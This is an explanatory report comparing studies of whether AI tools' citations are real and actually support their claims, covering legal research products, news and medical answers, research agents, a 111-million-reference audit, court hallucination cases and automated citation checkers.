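HalluHard tested only two models with search, and both had to follow an unusually demanding citation format. Studies of other products and questions help show whether citing real sources for unsupported claims is a more general problem. Most find it in some form, but few count bad references and unsupported claims separately. The closest match to HalluHard is Onweller and colleagues' 2026 test of research agents, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

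### Legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study that supplied most of HalluHard's legal questions, found that specialist legal AI tools often hallucinated even though they search legal databases before they answer. The tools it tested are sold by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant legal research companies in the United States, and search the companies' own databases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

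The researchers assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 were about law that had changed or that differs between courts, 30 were about simple facts, and 22 contained a false assumption. In spring 2024, the researchers typed each question into three commercial tools and also put it to GPT-4 without search. People with legal expertise scored every answer. Another scorer, who had not discussed the work with them, rescored 48 answers and agreed on 85.4% of them (a kappa of 0.77).

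| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, has about the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI when incomplete answers are counted, but a higher rate when they are left out. Magesh and colleagues found that when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than those of GPT-4 without search.

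An answer counts as hallucinated in this study if it contains false information ("incorrect") or if it makes a correct statement but cites a source that does not support it ("misgrounded"). An answer that correctly describes the right to same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded. The published rates combine the two categories.

Separate rates would still not match HalluHard's content-only failures, because the researchers judged grounding only for correct answers. An answer that gets the law wrong because the tool misread a real case is classed as "incorrect". Westlaw's tool, for example, cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the money. The Court had held the opposite. In an answer about *Bragg v. Linden Research*,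 the tool presented a company's announcement about its users' intellectual property as the court's position.

None of the 20 hallucinations that Magesh and colleagues print depends on an invented case, though one refers to a non-existent paragraph in a real set of bankruptcy rules. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate different mistakes, so the examples are weak evidence of how common each kind was.

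The study's researchers looked for the causes of hallucinations by comparing the tools' answers with the documents they listed as retrieved. Reasoning errors, which include misreading a retrieved passage, contributed to 61% of the hallucinated answers from Westlaw's tool and 28% of those from Lexis+ AI, or about 20% and 5% of all their answers, respectively. These are loose estimates of how often the tools misread a source, because the category also covers other elementary mistakes and the companies do not reveal exactly which passages the model received.

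Magesh and colleagues were stricter than HalluHard about legal authority. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, but did not mention that the court struck the law down in that decision. The opinion describes the law, so a grader that stopped at that passage could accept the claim. Citing law that did not apply, because of the court, the statute or a later ruling, contributed to 38% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI.

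HalluHard's judge would skip a sentence that has no citation, so it would also miss a problem that the researchers noticed in Westlaw's tool. The tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that it adds citations after it writes the answer and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as overruled. A lawyer then has no reference to check for a claim that is particularly likely to be wrong.

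These products have changed since 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the researchers finished testing the first, so the rates they measured don't show what a lawyer would get today.

### Medical answers

SourceCheckup, a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, tested whether the sources that language models cite support their medical statements. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about AI and health misinformation, reports that a valid link did not ensure that the sources fully supported an answer, even when the model could retrieve documents. This agrees with HalluHard's main finding, though the two studies used different questions and methods.

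The article also distinguishes whether a source suits the reader's situation from whether it exists and supports the claim. For example, a guideline for adults might fully support the dose in an answer but be the wrong guideline for a parent asking about a child. Neither SourceCheckup's test of support nor HalluHard's would catch that.

In *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease (a condition that causes a curved penis), two reviewers checked every source the chatbots cited. They allowed for four outcomes, one more than HalluHard. In the extra outcome, the link leads to a different source from the one named, but the linked page still contains the information. Under HalluHard's rules, a wrongly identified source normally fails both checks, so such a citation could count as unsupported content even though the linked page supports the claim.

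### News

Search does not always produce real links either. In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's journalism school tested eight AI search tools for the Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They gave each tool excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 news publishers and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

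The researchers checked all 1,600 answers by hand to see whether the tool had found the correct article, publisher and URL. More than 60% of the answers were wrong. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for xAI's Grok 3, which was then in beta. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 linked to error pages. DeepSeek credited the excerpt to the wrong source 115 times out of 200. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, never declined to answer, and expressed doubt only 15 times.

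These rates far exceed the 6% to 7% of claims with reference failures that Fan and colleagues found with search. The Tow Center tested older tools, but the difference in task probably explains more of the gap. A model answering a question about survival analysis can cite any suitable page, but in the Tow Center test only one article was correct, and some publishers had blocked the tools' web crawlers. Search may therefore fix references mainly when a model can choose its sources.

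Some of the bad links would still have let a reader confirm a claim. Several tools linked to copies of articles on Yahoo News or AOL, which deprives the original publisher of credit and traffic but leaves most or all of the text available. The test did not measure whether articles supported what the tools said about their content, because the tools only had to identify each article, not describe its content.

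The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC also looked at the content of answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers to news questions. The answers were in 14 languages and came from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, a broadcasting association's summary, reports serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. The sourcing category covers missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so it includes both answers that cite nothing and answers that misdescribe a real article. The 31% is therefore not a rate of fake citations or of unsupported claims.

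Gemini accounted for much of the total. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. If all four assistants supplied the same number of answers, the other three would average about 17%. ASIS also reports that, for questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in this one.

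The EBU was still using the October 2025 results when it called for new rules on AI and news in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). All four companies have updated their assistants since the journalists tested them.

### Research agents

In 2023, Liu and colleagues had human raters check the citations in answers from four AI search products (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat). On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Those products wrote fairly short answers, whereas a research agent can now run dozens of searches before it writes a long report. This gives it more evidence but also more chances to confuse one source with another.

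In 2026, Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions from two existing benchmarks, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. A program extracted each sentence and its citations from the models' reports, fetched the cited pages and checked whether each link worked. An automated judge then decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts. The table gives the results for six of the models.

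| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

GPT-5.4 shows the pattern most clearly. Only one of its 2,159 links failed, yet the cited pages supported fewer than half of its claims. Most of the unsupported claims cited a page on the right topic, so a reader who glanced at the page would probably notice nothing wrong.

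The results are similar for the two models that HalluHard also tested. Among the correctly cited claims in HalluHard's research questions, about 76% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 51% of GPT-5.2-thinking's were supported. Onweller and colleagues found 76.8% and 58.8%. The near-identical figures for Claude are partly luck, since the questions, instructions and judges all differed. Onweller and colleagues also do not specify how much reasoning GPT-5.2 did. Still, both teams found that Claude Opus 4.5 described its sources much more accurately than GPT-5.2, and that both models made many unsupported claims.

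Newer models did not always have higher support rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.7% against 51.8%), but Claude Opus 4.6 was 22.6 percentage points lower than Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 was 11.1 points lower than GPT-5.2. The newer models in the last two pairs may have interpreted their sources less accurately, but consulting more pages or making more specific claims could also have lowered their rates.

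Onweller and colleagues suggest a trade-off between the number of citations and their accuracy. OpenAI's models produced the most citations and had support rates between 39% and 59%, while Anthropic's models generally had higher rates. The pattern is not consistent, though, since GPT-5.2 had a higher support rate than both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some weaknesses in the method could make support look worse than it was. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it in that passage. If the citation was meant only for the last sentence, the judge checks the others against a page that was never cited for them. HalluHard's judge instead skips statements whose link to a source is unclear.

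The researchers adjusted their judge after reviewing between 50 and 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they do not report how often its verdicts matched human ones. Each model may also have attempted only about 30 questions rather than 130. For every model, the share of questions that produced a usable report matches a whole number out of 30 (83.3%, for example, is 25 out of 30), and several of these shares are impossible with 130 questions. Many reports contain dozens of citations, but citations from the same report are likely to share mistakes.

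The link check is also easier to pass than HalluHard's reference check. Any accessible page passes, even if the model gives the wrong author or date for it. But a real page behind a paywall can fail.

In a newer study, published in August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the top three open-source systems on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May. They checked each agent only against the material it had received, so a sentence could pass even if an earlier agent had distorted the source.

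Their judge, like HalluHard's, was GPT-5-mini. It had to detect errors and classify them by type. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, its labels exactly matched the human checkers' 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. Two people working independently had a kappa of 0.71, so the task was difficult for people too.

In AI-Q's finished reports, before the researchers changed the system, 87.6% of citations supported their statements and 64.5% of statements were fully supported. The 64.5% figure counts missing citations as failures, which HalluHard does not, so the 87.6% is the closer comparison. It is higher than the support rate of either model in HalluHard, although the two studies used different questions and tests of support.

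### Tasks with high support

In tests with search, Hirsch and colleagues found that agents handling one document at a time produced the best-supported output. The MS-Agent agent that summarises single web pages made errors in under 1% of its sentences. It runs on GPT-5 nano, a version of the model that had the highest average hallucination rate in HalluHard, where it had to answer without search. A weak model can evidently describe a document accurately under the right conditions.

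Those conditions make the task much easier than HalluHard's. The agent is given the document, so it does not have to decide which source to cite. It can leave out anything unclear, because it has not been asked a question that the document may not answer. The judge checks each sentence against the same text the agent received, so the agent cannot be penalized over a passage it never saw. Accuracy is still not guaranteed, since TrajectoryKit's summaries of single documents had far more errors than MS-Agent's.

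Support was also fairly high, at about 80%, when Onweller and colleagues limited research agents to two tool calls. With a limit of ten, it was 45.9% for GPT-5.4 and 74.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. An agent with two tool calls can read little, and its report may be short and general, with few citations. This is a reason to test smaller research tasks, but it doesn't show that two searches are enough to answer a hard question well.

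### Comparing the results

The table compares the main results. "Not separated" means the researchers counted that kind of failure together with other problems.

| Study | What it counts | Who judged | Source existence | Content support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues (research questions, with search) | Cited claims | Automated judge | 93–94% correctly identified | 51–76% of correctly cited claims |
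| Liu and colleagues | Sentences and citations | People | Not measured | 51.5% of sentences; 74.5% of citations |
| Magesh and colleagues | Whole answers | People | Not separated | Not separated; 17–33% of answers false or misgrounded |
| Tow Center | Whole answers | People | Over 60% of answers wrong about the article, publisher or address | Not measured |
| EBU | Whole answers | Journalists | Not separated; 31% with sourcing problems | Not separated |
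| Onweller and colleagues (leading commercial models) | Claims paired with citations | Automated judge | 94–100% of links work | 39–77% |
| Hirsch and colleagues (AI-Q reports) | Statements and citations | Automated judge | Not measured | 64.5% of statements; 87.6% of citations |
| Chaganti (small model, fixed collection) | Cited claims | Automated judge | Not measured; collection supplied | 45–58% |

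It would be a mistake to rank products by these percentages. Westlaw's tool hallucinated in 33% of its answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 with search hallucinated in 33.0% of its claims on HalluHard's legal questions. The numbers match, but an answer usually contains several claims and needs only one failure to count as hallucinated. If each of *n* claims fails independently with probability *p*, then:

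share of answers with at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each answer made five claims and 33% of claims failed independently, about 86% of answers would contain at least one failure. If only about 8% of claims failed, 33% of answers would still contain one. Failures tend to cluster in particular answers, so the real difference between the claim rate and the answer rate is smaller, but it could still be large.

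Scoring whole answers also penalises longer ones. Westlaw's tool averaged 350 words per answer, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that its longer answers had more chances to contain an error.

Standards of support differ just as much. Zhu and colleagues tell their judge to accept a citation if the source supports "some key points" of the statement. HalluHard's example about SimpleQA would pass that test because most of the description is right, but it fails HalluHard's own test because of the word "time-sensitive". Onweller and colleagues use a standard somewhere in between. Their judge accepts facts that are "supported or consistent" with the page and rejects those that are absent, contradicted or uncertain.

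The studies also differ in how they treat a correct statement without a citation. HalluHard ignores it. Magesh and colleagues call an answer incomplete if its key statements have no citations. Zhu and colleagues give the sentence a recall score of zero if it needed a citation, and the EBU's journalists could report a missing source. A developer could therefore improve a model's result in one study and worsen it in another just by making the model cite less often.

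The studies also use different kinds of questions. Fan and colleagues wanted a benchmark that would stay hard even when models can search the web. Magesh and colleagues deliberately included disputed and changing areas of law, and warn that their rates do not estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in everyday work. The Tow Center researchers acknowledge that people may not normally use a chatbot to trace an excerpt. The EBU's questions about current affairs are probably closest to ordinary use, but that study separates the two kinds of failure least clearly.

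Comparisons within one study are safer because the questions and the judge stay the same. Onweller and colleagues provide the widest such comparison that measures links and support separately. All of the 14 models they tested had a higher share of working links than of supported claims. The smallest gap was about 22 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5.

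## How can each kind of grounding be checked in practice?

A checker can confirm that a source exists by looking it up in a catalogue. Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent identifier that a registry links to the article's title, authors and date. A court decision has a volume and page number that a legal database can match to the names of the parties. A program can easily compare a citation with the catalogue's record, without understanding the source or having a copy of it.

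To confirm that a source supports a claim, someone has to find the relevant passage and decide whether its meaning matches the claim. Fan and colleagues' two students spent around 10 hours checking about 120 claims. At that pace, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,600 years to check as many citations as the 111 million references that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up with a program for *LLM hallucinations in the wild*.

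### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao and colleagues wanted to know how many invented references had reached the scientific literature. They took references from about 2.5 million papers in four collections: the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law), and PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles. For each reference, they tested only whether a work with that title exists.

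A program searched for each title in an index built from two catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found a match for 95.1% of the references. Many of the unmatched references came from non-academic sources or had titles that the program had extracted badly. A language model then removed the non-academic sources and cleaned up the titles, and a second search left 1.54% unmatched. The researchers looked for those on Google Scholar.

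A reference that is still unmatched after all this may be real, because no catalogue covers everything. Such references existed long before ChatGPT, so the researchers used the earlier years as a baseline. They estimated the increase with a regression, but the idea is simple:

hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. That came to roughly 12,700 references in August. Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 hallucinated references for all of 2025, assuming the trends continued to December.

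The total of 146,932 is less exact than it looks. Nearly two-thirds of the August figure comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers checked a 10% sample and apparently scaled up the result. The method also does not identify which unmatched references are fake, so nobody has a list of them. The researchers consider the figure conservative because their matching tolerates misspellings and formatting errors.

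Most of the affected papers have only a few bad references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Spot checks often miss so few bad references, but a program can look up every reference. If two of a paper's 50 references are invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has only a 19% chance of finding at least one of them.

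The audit was less strict than HalluHard's reference check, since a real title with the wrong authors or year could pass. It also did not check whether references supported the claims they were cited for. Zhao and colleagues describe real references cited for claims they do not support as more prevalent and harder to detect than fake references, but they did not count these cases. The audit's low percentages are therefore not evidence against HalluHard's much higher rates. The percentages also come from finished papers, whose authors chose many of the references themselves and may have removed some of the fakes.

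Invented references can also be spotted without a catalogue. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models against three sources. Accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same citation. The paper also tested a classifier that used only the text of each citation. Given a real and a fake citation from a model it had not trained on, it would rank the fake as more suspicious about 83% of the time. One clue was that fake citations listed fewer authors.

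These methods could help an editor decide which citations to look up first, but they don't replace the lookup, which takes little effort anyway. They also don't show whether a paper supports the claim it is cited for. Several models may agree on a paper because it is famous, even if it has nothing to do with the claim.

### When a lookup gives the wrong answer

Looking up a fake citation won't expose it if the catalogue contains the fake too. In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and attached one of the fake decisions to his opinion as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis then both added the full text of the fake decision, with links from its citations to other fake cases. Within a few days, both had replaced the text with an image and added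 a disclaimer.

Scholarly catalogues have a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and appear only because other papers cite them. Their method accepts a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so it could accept a fake one that several authors had copied.

A program also has to compare every part of the citation. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". Volume 995 of that series does have a decision at page 348, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A program that searched only for the number would find a real decision and miss that the names don't match.

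### What the court cases show

Both kinds of failure appear in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions that the legal researcher Damien Charlotin started in April 2025. It includes decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. Separate labels mark fabricated authorities, false quotations and misrepresented authorities. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the case best known for invented decisions, lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations.

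The database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools.

The decline may be partly because some recent cases haven't been added yet. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But the database held 719 in mid-December 2025, when Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) analysed it. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, Charlotin must have added a couple of hundred older cases since then, apart from any decided in the last two weeks of December. The recent quarters could grow in the same way, and the drop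 from the second quarter to the third is only 59 cases.

Better models are a plausible cause, but improvement has not been steady. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive default models of free ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 citations. The share that were fake or had the wrong case name fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a GPT-4o model from 2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The test included no models from 2026, which may have done better.

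Published totals for each label would show whether misrepresentation is replacing fabrication. Social Science Space reports only a ranking, with fabricated citations ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. Calvert (2026) reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that a US federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem often takes the form of "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases". This is one court's impression, but anyone could download Charlotin's data and count the labels by quarter.

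Even those totals would probably understate misrepresentation, because cases that nobody notices are not counted. A court clerk who cannot find a decision in any database knows at once that something is wrong, but has to read a real decision to discover that it does not support a claim.

### Software that checks support

An automated support checker, such as HalluHard's judge, uses a language model to assess whether text from the cited source supports the claim. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested how well language models can check legal citations.

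The researchers took 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers had filed in federal appeals courts before 2022, when AI-written text was unlikely, and planted errors in half of them. Some citations led to no case or to a case with a different name. Others had a wrong page number, a quotation with one or two words changed, or a claim that no longer matched the decision. They also added 300 descriptions of court rulings that language models had written for an earlier study. In total, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations contained an error.

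The best system was an agent running on GPT-5. It searched legal databases, kept a written record of its assessment of each citation, and updated the record after every step. It needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt.

The agent found 84.4% of the errors, a measure called recall. Its score on F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of its warnings that were correct), was much lower, at 55.0%:

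F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The two figures imply a precision of about 41%, so most of the agent's warnings were false alarms. If both figures count individual citations, the agent wrongly flagged around 40% of the good ones. Real filings should usually have a smaller share of bad citations than this test, where it was about a quarter. If only 5% were bad and the agent performed equally well, about one warning in ten would be correct.

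Some of those false alarms may have flagged real mistakes by the original lawyers. When the researchers ran the agent on older briefs filed in state supreme courts, it found several genuine citation errors. A lawyer might also accept many false alarms, since each takes a few minutes to check and a missed error can lead to a fine, though someone still has to read the source behind every warning.

The agent reliably detected non-existent cases and mismatched names. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations, 83.2% of misrepresented decisions and only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. The figure for page numbers is low partly because free databases often lack the page numbering of the printed reports.

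The 83.2% for misrepresentation is less impressive than it looks. Only 42 of the 300 model-written descriptions were correct, so a checker that rejected all 300 without reading them would have been right 86% of the time. Descriptions that get a ruling entirely wrong are also easier to catch than claims that slightly overstate their source, as many of HalluHard's content failures do.

Altered quotations are easier to check because a program can search the source for the exact words. If a model has to quote the passage it relies on, the same kind of search can find that passage, but the reader still has to judge whether it supports the claim.

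Tools for ordinary users are starting to combine both checks. Charlotin has built one called PelAIkan, and two master's students at Georgia Tech have released an open-source one called Mellea-LRC. Mellea-LRC extracts the case citations from a filing, then checks whether each case is real and whether it supports the text. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) reports that the tool takes about eight minutes per document and that the team tried it on 26 court filings with false citations.

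The tool uses a framework from IBM that makes a language model try again until its output satisfies rules written in ordinary code. These rules can require a verdict on every citation, but they cannot guarantee that the verdict is right. The announcement gives no accuracy figures, so it is not yet clear whether the tool handles misrepresentation better than the Princeton agent.

### Do readers check?

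Many invented references get through moderation and peer review. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references in arXiv submissions pass moderation, but arXiv's moderators do not set out to check reference lists. The researchers also compared the preprint and published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv papers whose preprints had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after peer review and editing.

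Lawyers have a stronger incentive to check, because a judge may fine them. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson document that some have still told courts they lacked the time. People who represent themselves often have no subscription to a legal database. They accounted for about 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's database in June 2026, according to UNC Law Library.

These are failures of the easier check, and readers are probably worse at catching unsupported claims, which take longer to check and arouse less suspicion. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for the wrong proposition will pass a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's tool for checking whether a decision is still good law. Passing that search could easily make a reader more confident in a claim that the case does not support.

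The arXiv and bioRxiv figures show how many bad references survived, but not how many readers tried to check them or how much a citation raises a reader's trust in the sentence before it. A reader might also trust a paper without relying on the one sentence that has a bad reference.

Courts increasingly require both checks. Calvert reports that in April 2026 another federal appeals court held in *United States v. Farris* that lawyers must verify "the citations and propositions" they submit. In May, Florida's supreme court changed its rules to require filers to verify that authorities exist and "are accurately cited".

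### One claim through both checks

In May 2025, a defendant's lawyer filed a brief in *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a defamation case in a federal court in Pennsylvania. According to the brief, a Pennsylvania court had emphasised that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement, even if the statement was embarrassing or upsetting. The brief cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, 916 A.2d 1123, 1128–29 (Pa. Super. Ct. 2007). Liu, Stammbach and Henderson use this citation as an example of misrepresentation, and a reader could check it in four steps.

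| Step | Result | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Look up volume 916, page 1123 of the Atlantic Reporter, second series | A decision begins there | The citation leads to a real case |
| Compare the names, court and year | They match *Blackwell v. Eskin* | The brief identifies the case correctly |
| Read pages 1128–29 | The rule is not there | The cited pages do not support the claim |
| Read the rest of the decision | The rule is not there either | The case does not support the claim, so a wrong page number is not the explanation |

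A program could complete the first two steps with a legal database, and the citation would pass HalluHard's reference check. The claim would look sound to a reader who stopped there. The third step takes a few minutes, and the fourth takes longer because the reader has to recognise the rule however the judges worded it, and has to read the whole judgment before concluding that the rule isn't there.

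The reader still would not know whether the rule is correct. Another Pennsylvania decision may well require plaintiffs to identify the exact words they are suing over. If so, the lawyer could keep the sentence and cite that decision instead, after reading it. Otherwise the lawyer would have to delete the sentence or replace it with something that is in *Blackwell*.
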